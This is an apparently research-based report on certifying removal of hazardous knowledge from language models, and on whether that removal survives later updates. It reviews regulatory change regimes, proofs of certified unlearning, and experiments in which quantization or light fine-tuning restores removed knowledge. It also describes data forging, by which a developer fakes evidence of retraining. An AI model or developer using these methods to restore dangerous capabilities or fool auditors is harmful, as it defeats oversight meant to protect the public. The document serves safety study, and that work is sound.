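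For a high-risk system used in hiring or education, the provider therefore writes the list of foreseen changes, does the assessment and later decides whether an update is on the list. No independent body sees any of this beforehand. For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, an independent assessor may be involved. CERRE notes that a provider can also choose how broad to make its first assessment, which affects how many later changes will need a new assessment.

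CERRE points out that changes still have to stay within the boundaries of the original risk assessment. If a change proves substantial, the provider may not have to repeat the whole assessment. The EU's general guide to product rules, on which the AI Act's concept of substantial modification draws, says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification has not affected.

CERRE suggests that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, sorted by where they occur. Its proposed list includes fine-tuning, unlearning, new tools, revised system prompts, altered safety filters and changes in human oversight. Removing knowledge through unlearning is also an update, and it might affect how well the model does its certified job. CERRE also points to draft guidance for the EU's cybersecurity law on digital products, where the test is whether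 a software update introduces new ways to attack, enables new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported the series in which CERRE's paper appeared. CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents, but its advice to keep routine updates outside the regime would suit them.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026, changed parts of Article 43 of the AI Act. The Commission's online text does not yet include the changes. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) unchanged, but postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's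 guidelines on substantial modification, so nobody has much experience of how regulators will apply the concept.

### FedRAMP's three classes

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorizing cloud services, sorts significant changes partly by how often the provider makes them. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* page distinguishes three types:

| Type | Typical change | Agency approval |
|---|---|---|
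| Routine recurring | Regular patches, fixes and improvements | Not needed |
| Adaptive | Larger feature updates, or adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Needed |
| Transformative | Replacing a critical supplier, or adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way | Needed |

For the second and third types, the provider first discusses its security impact analysis with the agency's authorizing official, who decides whether the agency may use the service. An independent assessor then prepares a test plan, and the official approves it before the provider makes the change. The assessor tests the result afterwards. If the official finds the result unacceptable, the provider has to reduce the risks or return to the previous version. For a small adaptive change, the official may accept a letter from the assessor instead of the full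 documents.

Regular updates are a reasonable sign that a provider has a well-practised process and staff who know what usually goes wrong, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a particular change. A company could fine-tune its model in exactly the same way on the first of every month and get a harmful result only in July, because of something in July's data.

FedRAMP marked this page as legacy material on 24 June 2026, during its move to new consolidated rules, so the classes may no longer apply in this form. They also concern the security and privacy of the service, so an update that restored a model's knowledge of nerve agents without affecting any customer's data might not count as significant under them.

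### What a monthly schedule would involve

None of these arrangements applies to removal certificates, but each would ask something different of a developer that updated a certified model every month:

| Arrangement | Preparation | Every month |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria maintenance | The original evaluation | Write an impact analysis, run regression tests and wait for the authority's ruling |
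| FIPS 140-3 revalidation | The original validation | Send the new version to a laboratory, then wait for the CMVP |
| EUCC patch management | Have a laboratory assess the patch procedure | Apply the patch and notify the certification body or laboratory within five working days |
| FDA change plan | Agree the changes, methods and pass marks with the regulator | Follow the plan and release without a new submission |
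| AI Act | Describe the expected changes in the first assessment | Check that the update stays within the description |
| FedRAMP | Authorization of the service | Classify the update and, unless it is routine, obtain approval and independent testing |

The first two would soon fall behind monthly releases. If each decision took three months, the developer would have released the February, March and April models by the time it had a ruling on January's. Under NIST's rule on modules still in the queue, the developer could not submit February's model until NIST had finished with January's, so most of its versions would go uncertified.

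Advance approval removes the wait, but the developer must describe a year of updates before making them. It can predict that it will fine-tune the model on customer conversations, but perhaps not that a large customer will ask for a chemistry tutor in July. Under a narrow plan, the tutor update would go to a laboratory. A plan that allowed "fine-tuning on educational material" would include it, even if the certifier had not thought about chemistry when it agreed to the wording. The certifier's judgement of whether a change is minor then depends on how well it can foresee what a general phrase will allow.

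If a certificate covered only a model's weights, EUCC's first case would help with some changes outside them. A developer could improve the search function and only have to report the change, as long as a laboratory had confirmed that the function could not alter the weights. For updates to the weights themselves, the developer and certifier would have to agree in advance on a kind of training that both considered minor. They would need evidence about how models respond to such training, which a patch-handling procedure cannot provide.

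An update can also cause problems in somebody else's system. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its scores to others, including one that warns when patients get worse after an operation. The supplier improves the first system's accuracy under a plan declared in advance. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the warning system performs worse even though nobody has changed it. A model developer with thousands of business customers would face this problem on a larger scale every month, and its certifier could not have tested the model in all their systems.

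Even with advance approval, small changes can add up to a major one, because each update can stay within the plan. CERRE proposes a possible safeguard for the AI Act, a periodic check of whether smaller updates have together become a substantial modification. It adds that regulators should weigh this against the extra work for providers. With monthly releases, an annual check would mean comparing December's model directly with the certified one.

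## Does it matter whether removal was proved or only tested?

Before a developer and a certifier can agree that a kind of training is minor, they have to know whether the removal certificate rests on a mathematical proof or on test results. A proof shows that the developer's method produces models statistically close to ones that never trained on certain documents, and it can stay valid through updates that nobody has examined. Test results show that one model failed to display certain knowledge when evaluators examined it, and they apply only to that model. But the proofs concern documents, and a regulator worried about nerve agents cares about what knowledge the model still has.

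### The definition of certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compared two ways of arriving at a model. In one, the developer trains on a whole dataset and then removes an example. In the other, the developer trains without that example from the start. Training involves chance, so each route could produce many different models. Removal counts as certified if every possible result is almost equally likely by either route:

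e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

- D is the training dataset, x is the example to remove, and D∖x is the dataset without it.
- A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the model that it produces from D.
- M is the removal procedure, which receives the trained model, the dataset and x.
- T is any set of possible models, such as all those that would score 30% or more on a quiz.
- P is the probability, given the random choices in training and removal.
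- ε (epsilon) is a number above zero that limits how far the two probabilities can differ.

With ε = 0.1, the ratio must lie between about 0.905 and 1.105. Suppose a model that never saw x has a 4% chance of scoring 30% or more. A model that saw x and then went through removal would have a chance between 3.6% and 4.4%. Because the limit holds for every set T, it also covers tests that nobody has invented yet. An examiner given one model, equally likely to come from either route, could guess its origin correctly at most 52.5% of the time.

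A looser version adds a second number, δ (delta), so each probability can be at most e^ε times the other, plus δ. Roughly, δ caps the chance that the stricter limit fails.

Requiring the two models to have similar weights would not be enough. Guo and colleagues show this with a simple model that has a separate weight for each training example. That weight is exactly zero if the example was absent from the data. If removal leaves a tiny nonzero weight, the result is very close to the right model, but anyone who inspects that weight can tell that the example was once in the data.

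### Why the guarantee survives an update

Suppose the developer updates the model after removal. The guarantee carries over to the new version in these steps:

1. Choose any set W of updated models, for example those that score 30% or more after fine-tuning.
2. Let T be the set of all models that the update would turn into members of W.
3. The updated model is in W exactly when the model before the update was in T.
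4. The original guarantee covers every set, including T, so the probabilities of being in T by the two routes differ by a factor of at most 1.105.
5. The probabilities of ending up in W therefore differ by at most the same factor.

*Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) gives this argument for the version with δ, which also stays the same. If the update involves chance, such as a random order of training examples, the argument holds for each possible outcome and so for their average. Twelve monthly updates count as one long update, so the number of updates makes no difference. Researchers call this property immunity to post-processing. It comes from differential privacy, a method of limiting what anyone can learn about a single person's data from a published result. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) relies on it to let developers fine-tune for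 any number of rounds without weakening the guarantee.

With a proof of removal, the developer could quantize the model or fine-tune it on unrelated conversations without anyone having to repeat the analysis. Neither Common Criteria nor FIPS 140 offers anything comparable, since both require someone to examine each change or at least document it.

However, the guarantee still only compares the certified model with a never-trained one. Suppose the developer of the invented model in the first section turns it into a chemistry tutor, and the same update would raise a never-trained model's chance of scoring 30% or more on the quiz from 4% to 40%. The certified model's chance is now between 36.2% and 44.2%. The factor has not changed and the proof is still correct, but the model has become about ten times as likely to fail the quiz.

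### Updates that break the guarantee

The comparison is useful only if the developer could have made the same update without ever having had the removed data. The clearest violation is training on that data again. If the next batch of web text contains copies of the removed documents, the inequality still holds formally, but the comparison model has now been trained on them too.

Merging can cause a different problem if the developer averages the certified model with a copy from before the removal, perhaps to recover some lost ability. The second route has no equivalent step, because a developer that never trained on the documents would have no such copy. It also has no equivalent to using the removed documents to choose between candidate updates.

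A proof of removal can also fail when people choose what to delete after seeing the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) reports that several earlier proofs assumed this choice did not depend on the randomness in training. The paper constructs sequences of deletion requests for which methods with perfect guarantees under that assumption produce models clearly different from retrained ones. Adding a little noise defeated these particular sequences, but the paper's own proofs require more noise than that.

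Requests to remove hazardous knowledge would often depend on the model itself, because evaluators would test it, find that it is good at a dangerous subject and ask the developer to remove the documents responsible. A certifier would therefore need to check that the proof allows for such requests, especially since *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning definitions which don't are still popular. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) criticizes even the definitions designed for such requests. One reason is that the requests themselves can reveal information, for example when a published model identifies one person and many members of that person's group then ask for deletion.

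### Removing documents and removing knowledge

Even a perfect proof that documents were removed may not show whether the model still knows their subject. Suppose the developer removes 40,000 documents about nerve agents, but several chemistry textbooks that remain in the training data cover the same reactions. A model trained without the 40,000 documents could learn the reactions from the textbooks, and a model that matches it exactly would know them too. Filtering the documents out before training has the same limit.

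Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for claims about a precisely specified set of training data. They treat removing a subject or a dangerous ability as a separate problem, because someone has to decide where the subject ends, and the training data can't determine that. For example, a rule against helping with bombs might cover only step-by-step instructions or much of chemistry.

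Removing data can also require a model to lose skills, not just facts. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the company later claims to have removed the solutions, its model should be no better at mathematics than one trained without them. A quiz on the original problems would miss any remaining improvement, because the model could refuse to answer them and still do better on others.

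Where the only aim is to control what users see, Yoon and colleagues accept the objection that it may be enough for a model not to answer. They do not accept it where the removal has to withstand later processing of the model. Most updates are later processing, so a certificate meant to last through them needs more than a record of refusals.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a related distinction between removing data's influence on a model's weights and suppressing information in its outputs. A model can combine patterns from many documents into an answer that none of them contains, so there may be no particular document to remove.

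### Which models have proofs

The proof by Guo and colleagues covers linear models, which add up weighted features of the input, when the training objective has a single best solution. Their method estimates how the best weights would shift without the removed example and adjusts the weights to match. The small remaining error could reveal something about the example, so the developer has to hide it with random noise built into the original training.

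The method keeps a running total of the possible error from all removals so far. When the total exceeds a preset limit, the developer must retrain from scratch. Common Criteria reviewers have to judge when minor changes have added up to a major one, whereas here the developer can calculate when the limit has been passed.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues classified a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network trained on public images. The method allowed over 10,000 removals before retraining, and each took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The loss of accuracy was larger when the network that produced the features was also trained on private data. On photographs of house numbers, with ε at about 0.1 and ten removals allowed before retraining, accuracy was 71.2%. A network that used differential privacy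 throughout reached only 22.7%.

Neural networks are harder because their training objectives can have many separate low points. Removing an example might have sent training towards a different one, which makes it difficult to calculate where the weights would have ended up. Guo and colleagues left this case open, but researchers have since made progress on it:

- *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a similar correction without requiring a single best solution, at the price of a looser error bound.
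- *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) proves a guarantee for such objectives with a method that needs only gradients, the ordinary signals of which direction to adjust the weights.
- *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) continues training on the remaining data while adding noise, and each noisy step strengthens the guarantee.
- *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition to models that keep learning, so that the guarantee must hold at every point in time. It finds a conflict between this requirement and keeping older skills.

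Buyers would have to check the numbers in a removal guarantee as carefully as they check a Security Target. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) used ε = 1 for a simple linear classifier, which allows an outcome's probability to differ by a factor of 2.7 between the model after removal and one never trained on the removed data. For a neural network it used ε = 100, which raises that factor to a 44-digit number. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance in the model never trained on the data could then be certain after removal, so the guarantee excludes almost nothing.

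A differential privacy guarantee is also weaker for larger groups of documents, because the limits for individual documents add up. If ε is 0.1 for each document, it is 100 for a group of 1,000. To keep it at 0.1 for the whole group, the developer would need an ε of 0.0001 per document, which requires much more noise.

None of this yet provides a practical proof of removal for a large language model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes exact unlearning as computationally infeasible at that scale. Developers can split the data among separately trained parts of a system, so that a deletion requires retraining only one part, but the survey describes the overhead of this method as prohibitive too. A certifier also can't prove removal from a finished model without knowing how the developer trained it. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) shows that any removal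 method proved to work for every training procedure can do no better than retraining.

### What a test result covers

A test examines only one of the sets in the definition. The invented model's score of 26% shows that it probably belongs to the set of models that score under 30%. An update could move it out of that set, and evaluators can't tell from the original score how likely this is. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which a little further training, or even quantization, restored information that a model had supposedly lost.

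A relearning test goes slightly further, since it shows the effect of one kind of further training. But the result depends heavily on how that training is done. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some models seemed robust after further training on ordinary data but recovered most of the removed content when the training also included the removed data. With one common training algorithm, no model recovered anything, including the reference model that had never been trained on the data, so passing that version of the test would not have been evidence of removal.

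Evaluators can still aim tests directly at the dangerous subject, which they cannot do with proofs. They can also test a model without access to the developer's training data, which may be confidential. But they need to know what score to expect. A model that never saw the 40,000 documents might score 33% by reasoning from general chemistry and exceed the invented certificate's 30% limit, while a model that refused every question would pass. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend comparison with a retrained reference model, or with the best available substitute if retraining is too expensive. Some benchmarks include such a reference, but WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, does not.

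*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) tries to avoid needing a reference. It proposes a statistical condition on a model's outputs that auditors can check, and proves that the condition implies approximate removal if the model also stays useful. This could make claims about data easier to audit, but it would not determine which facts belong to a dangerous subject.

### Can the weights show that removal took place?

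Evaluators could inspect a model's weights instead of its answers. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, distinguishes these two approaches. However, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that weights alone cannot prove removal, because different data can produce the same weights.

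At each training step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would adjust the weights and applies the average. Two batches with different examples can have nearly the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore replace every batch in its training records that contains a removed example with one that does not but has nearly the same average, and present the result as proof of retraining without having changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

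They tested it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. To forge each step, they drew random batches from the other examples and kept the one with the closest result. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step differed from the real one by about 0.000001. Even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the difference stayed below 0.0001. An inspector has to tolerate some difference, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

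They conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim of removal only about the procedure it used. This holds even for mathematically proved claims, since the proof doesn't apply if the developer ran a different procedure.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) replied in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the existing forgeries are easy to detect. They measured how much results vary between repeats of the same training step, for several kinds of network and data. The errors from forging were often at least thousands of times larger than this hardware noise, so an inspector who set the tolerance at the noise level would catch them. Suliman and colleagues also describe an earlier, stricter proposal by Baluta and colleagues to tolerate no error, which they think is unrealistic when the original hardware is no longer available.

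*The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows mathematically that a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless someone has engineered the data. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer that wanted to cheat would engineer the data.

These replies weaken the attack more than they weaken the conclusion. Suliman and colleagues' inspector detects forgeries by recalculating steps from the training records, which is already a check on the procedure. An inspector with only the final weights would have no steps to recalculate. Similarly, in FIPS 140 revalidation, a new laboratory needs the source code of both versions as well as the finished module.

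One inspection isn't enough for a model that is updated regularly. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out that people also need to know that the developer has not added their data back later. Its proposed protocol requires the developer to prove, at every round of training or removal, that it updated the model and the dataset honestly.

### How the claim decides which updates matter

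A certificate that rests on a proof about documents and one that rests on a test of knowledge are therefore vulnerable to different updates:

| Update | Proof about documents | Test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Still holds | Needs a new test |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated conversations | Still holds | Needs a new test |
| Training on new texts about the subject by other authors | Still holds | Likely to fail |
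| Training on text that includes the removed documents | No longer useful | May fail |
| Merging with a version from before the removal | No longer holds | May fail |

The third row is the most important for hazardous knowledge. A developer could teach its model about nerve agents from newly written textbooks, and a certificate about the 40,000 documents would remain true. If the developer had instead removed one news article at the request of the person it described, adding that article back would invalidate the certificate, even if no quiz could detect the difference.

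## Which model updates bring removed knowledge back?

In experiments, quantization and a little further training have each restored much of the knowledge that researchers had removed from language models. Training on text related to the removed subject does this most reliably, but training on unrelated text has also done it. Models whose original training data excluded the subject have needed much more training to learn it. Researchers have hardly tested whether merging models or continuing pretraining also restores removed knowledge.

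Most of the models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, like the invented model in the first section. None was close to the leading systems of 2026, so the results show what can happen but not how often it would happen in a much larger model.

Three removal methods come up repeatedly. Gradient ascent, the common form of unlearning, trains a model to do worse at predicting the unwanted text. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) scrambles the model's internal representation of that text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text as an example of a bad answer and trains the model to prefer it less. Gradient ascent and NPO can ruin a model, so researchers usually also train it normally on text it should keep, or penalize it for answering differently from the original model on that text.

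### Quantization

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization can bring removed knowledge back, even though it involves no further training. They used MUSE, a benchmark in which researchers remove either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels from a model trained on them. MUSE measures how closely the model can continue a passage word for word and how well it answers questions about the content.

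With safeguarded removal methods, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. These are the word-for-word scores for the novels, out of 100:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
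| Gradient ascent, penalty for different answers | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, training on kept text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, penalty for different answers | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

In the fourth row, removal reduced the model's knowledge to the level of a model never trained on the books, and 4-bit quantization then restored most of what had been removed. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a rise from 13% to about 89% of the original knowledge. The 89% compares 75.6 with the quantized original's 85.3, because quantization had also reduced the original model's memory.

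The explanation lies in how quantization rounds each weight. With N bits, the rounded weight is

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here max|w| is the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs, and Δ is the distance between neighbouring permitted values. If the largest weight is 200, Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If removal changes one weight from 3 to 8, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 7.8, so most of the change survives.

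Removal methods with safeguards deliberately make small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Many weights therefore round to the same 4-bit values as they would have in the original model. Some small changes do survive, since a weight that moves from 12 to 13 crosses the rounding boundary at 12.5, but apparently too few survive in these models to keep the knowledge removed.

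Zhang and colleagues also tried two more elaborate 4-bit methods, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors. On the news articles, these methods raised one model's word-for-word score from 14.1 to 33.7 and 33.2, about the same as the 33.8 from simple rounding. Choosing a better quantization tool would therefore not have helped. A model trained with gradient ascent and no safeguard still scored zero after 4-bit rounding, but it also scored zero on questions about material it was supposed to keep.

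### Removal methods that survive rounding

If small changes are the cause, larger ones should help. Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which makes larger changes but only in the parts of the network most involved with the unwanted text. For the model in the fourth row of the table, SURE lowered the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the 13.6 of a model never trained on the novels.

But this also lowered the same model's 4-bit score on related material that it should have kept, from 51.3 to 35.5. When Zhang and colleagues combined SURE with gradient ascent and training on kept text, the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. They also warn that the results depend heavily on the settings.

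Later methods try to get the same protection for less damage. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, argue that removal tends to leave a model in a narrow spot, where even a small shift of the weights restores the old behaviour. Their method simulates rounding during removal, so that the model settles somewhere less delicate, and changes only the layers that matter most for forgetting. These are their 4-bit results for questions about the news articles, after removal with a penalty for different answers:

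| Removal | Questions on removed articles | Questions on kept articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Gradient ascent with SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Gradient ascent with the new method | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| NPO | 53.7 | 48.8 |
| NPO with SURE | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| NPO with the new method | 29.3 | 31.6 |

The new method kept noticeably more of the wanted knowledge than SURE when both used gradient ascent, but barely more when both used NPO. In both cases it kept less than removal without protection. The figures for the older methods match those of Zhang and colleagues to the decimal, so they are probably copied and are not an independent replication of the 2024 finding.

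MASC, a method described in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), held up better under 4-bit quantization. Its word-for-word score stayed at 0.9 on the novels but rose from 1.1 to 5.8 on the news articles. Its score for questions about the articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the 36.0 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a 4-bit model that had never trained on the articles. So rounding does not always undo removal, although this evidence comes from the same benchmark as the failures.

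*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) freezes the original weights and puts the whole removal into a small add-on called an adapter. This concentrates the change so that more of it survives quantization, in this case rounding to 4 bits. But *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had concluded that removal through adapters is particularly easy to undo by further training. A developer that chose a removal method to withstand quantization could therefore make the removal easier to undo by fine-tuning.

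Removal can also survive rounding because it has badly damaged the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that 4-bit quantization, rephrased questions and worked examples in the prompt all failed to restore knowledge removed by gradient ascent from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. The paper calls this state "reversible catastrophic forgetting" because further training can bring the knowledge back, though rounding is too slight a change to do so.

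### Fine-tuning on related and unrelated text

Hu and colleagues tested whether training on harmless public information would restore hazardous knowledge. They removed texts on biological and cyber hazards from two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B, and then fine-tuned the models on general information about related topics. They made sure that this text didn't contain the answers to the test questions. Another AI model graded the answers to 70 questions from the WMDP benchmark on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the results for Zephyr-7B when removal used adapters:

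| Removal method | Before removal | After removal | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent, training on kept text | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1 | 5.08 |

All three methods brought the model to or near the bottom of the scale, and all three lost most of their effect. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found something similar for RMU on Zephyr-7B. Removal lowered the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and slight fine-tuning on text that did not cover the questions brought it back to 61.6%.

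Hu and colleagues suggest that removal suppresses pieces of text without breaking the associations between them, so that training on one piece revives the other. They checked this with an artificial example. They trained Llama 2 7B on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, and then removed the lists. Further training on lists that stopped at "Anthony" also brought back "Mark", depending on how often the pair had originally appeared:

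| Times the pair appeared | Lists completed with "Mark" after further training |
|---|---|
| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

The kind of text also mattered, with training on lists of women's names bringing the pair back in 20% of cases and training on gibberish in 9%. If hazardous knowledge behaves like the names, widely repeated facts would return more easily than rare ones. That would be mildly reassuring, since those facts are also the easiest to find elsewhere. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account along these lines, in which related text can move a model back towards the removed knowledge without containing any of it. The account covers only facts learned by fine-tuning.

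After unlearning with RMU, Hu and colleagues found it easy to restore the model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but could not get it to complete sentences about the same material. An evaluator who used only one of these formats would have reached a conclusion about whether the knowledge had returned that depended on the format.

A developer is more likely to fine-tune a model on ordinary tasks than on a removed subject such as virology. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares training on the removed subject with training on unrelated tasks, namely school mathematics problems, film-review sentiment and sentence comparison. Both weakened removal, and training on the removed subject weakened it more. But the removal methods that best withstood one kind of training did not always best withstand the other. A relearning test that uses only the removed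 subject may therefore rank two methods in the wrong order for a developer who plans to train its model on mathematics.

*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports the case closest to a routine update. Removing the MUSE news articles had made a model worse at answering questions in general, so the researchers fine-tuned it on a large public set of instructions and answers, intending only to repair the damage. Its general score recovered, and so did its knowledge of the removed articles. The instruction set was unlikely to contain the news, so the researchers inferred that the knowledge had stayed in the weights throughout.

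The sentence structure of new training data may matter as much as its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies shared syntax as a hidden cause of removed knowledge returning. In its experiments, training on questions about different fictional authors could revive removed facts if those questions had the same sentence structure as the removed ones. A company that screened its training data by topic would let such questions through.

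### Facts learned early and facts taught later

Training a large model without a subject takes a great deal of computing, so in many of these experiments researchers teach a finished model new facts, such as invented authors or recent news, and then try to remove them. This is a weakness because a certificate for hazardous knowledge would concern what the model learned during pretraining, its original training on huge amounts of text.

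Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, compared the two. They define removal in a way that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If a removal method really deletes the founding date, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably between the two cases. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where U is the removal method, θ is the weights before removal, Y is the correct answer and I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

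Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it:

1. They collect facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and divide them into five groups.
2. They remove all five groups from the model.
3. They train the model again on four of the groups.
4. They question it about the fifth.

If the model answers correctly in step 4, the knowledge must already have been in the weights, because the model could not have learned it from the other four groups. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy in step 4 divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training.

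On Llama 3 8B, Deeb and Roger used this test on gradient ascent combined with training on kept text, on RMU, and on training with wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when removal had lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. These facts included historical dates, school and university subjects, and hazardous topics from WMDP. Each group had only 157 questions, so they estimate an uncertainty of up to about 5.5 percentage points.

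Deeb and Roger also taught the model the birth years of invented people and then removed them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but under 35% for the other two methods. To check that the birth years couldn't be guessed, they gave the same training to a model that had never learned any of them, and it got at most 31.2% right. So the two methods seemed to delete facts taught by fine-tuning, but they had mostly hidden facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger used only one set of fine-tuned facts and leave open how general the difference is.

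*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process both images and text. On average, the eight removal methods it tested erased pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. The paper's explanation is that a model can forget recently taught facts without losing other abilities by returning to its state before it learned them. The model has no such earlier state for pretrained knowledge, so under the paper's assumptions, forgetting that knowledge must weaken some other ability.

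This affects how much a certifier could rely on the MUSE results above. Researchers had taught those models the novels and the news by fine-tuning, so a method that survived quantization there might do worse on knowledge from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also reported failures on a second benchmark, RWKU, but the methods designed to survive quantization would need the same test.

### Removal methods that survive further training

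In some removal methods, the developer simulates later fine-tuning and adjusts the model until the simulated training no longer restores the knowledge. ILU, one of the methods that *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reviews, adds a penalty based on several ordinary training tasks, so that the knowledge should stay removed whichever of those tasks the developer later trains on.

A model could also resist fine-tuning because it has become hard to teach anything, and such a model would be useless to a developer who wants to update it. *Not All Change Is Damage* therefore measures both whether the removed knowledge stays away during continued fine-tuning and whether the model learns the new tasks. A certifier would need both figures, since a damaged model could score well on the first alone.

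The results so far are discouraging. Deeb and Roger tested one method designed to make fine-tuning difficult, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that fine-tuning undid both its own method, K-FADE, and earlier ones. Nearly all the accuracy on the WMDP biology questions returned after 200 training steps (single adjustments of the weights). K-FADE resisted fine-tuning better than the earlier methods when the new text came from Wikipedia, but not when it came from related scientific papers.

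The same paper proposes a remedy that takes little computation. K-FADE produces a fixed change to the weights, which a developer can reapply after each round of fine-tuning. This works only while the developer controls the model, for example when customers send in training data and use the result through the developer's servers. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the change out.

### Models that never saw the subject

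Filtering the training data is the natural comparison, because it leaves nothing to bring back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some without documents about biological threats. Their filter flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and a small classifier then judged the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

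They then trained the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subject. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts the internal processing of hazardous text.

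*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares removal and filtering under the same further training, which mixed equal amounts of text about the missing subject and other text. It measures how much training each model needed to predict text about the subject as well as a model trained on everything:

| How the developer kept the knowledge out | Training steps | Tokens about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Removal with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
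| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM confines the unwanted subject to one part of the network during training. In this comparison, filtering withstood seven times as much further training as removal did, but 92 million tokens were enough to undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used different models and tests, so the two papers don't give a single figure for how much training a filtered model can withstand.

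Even the larger amount is small compared with the text used in a major update. If the developer of a filtered model continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens of web text, and 1% of them concerned the missing subject, the model would be trained on 500 million tokens about it, more than O'Brien and colleagues used. A developer that relies on filtering would have to filter every later batch of training text as well.

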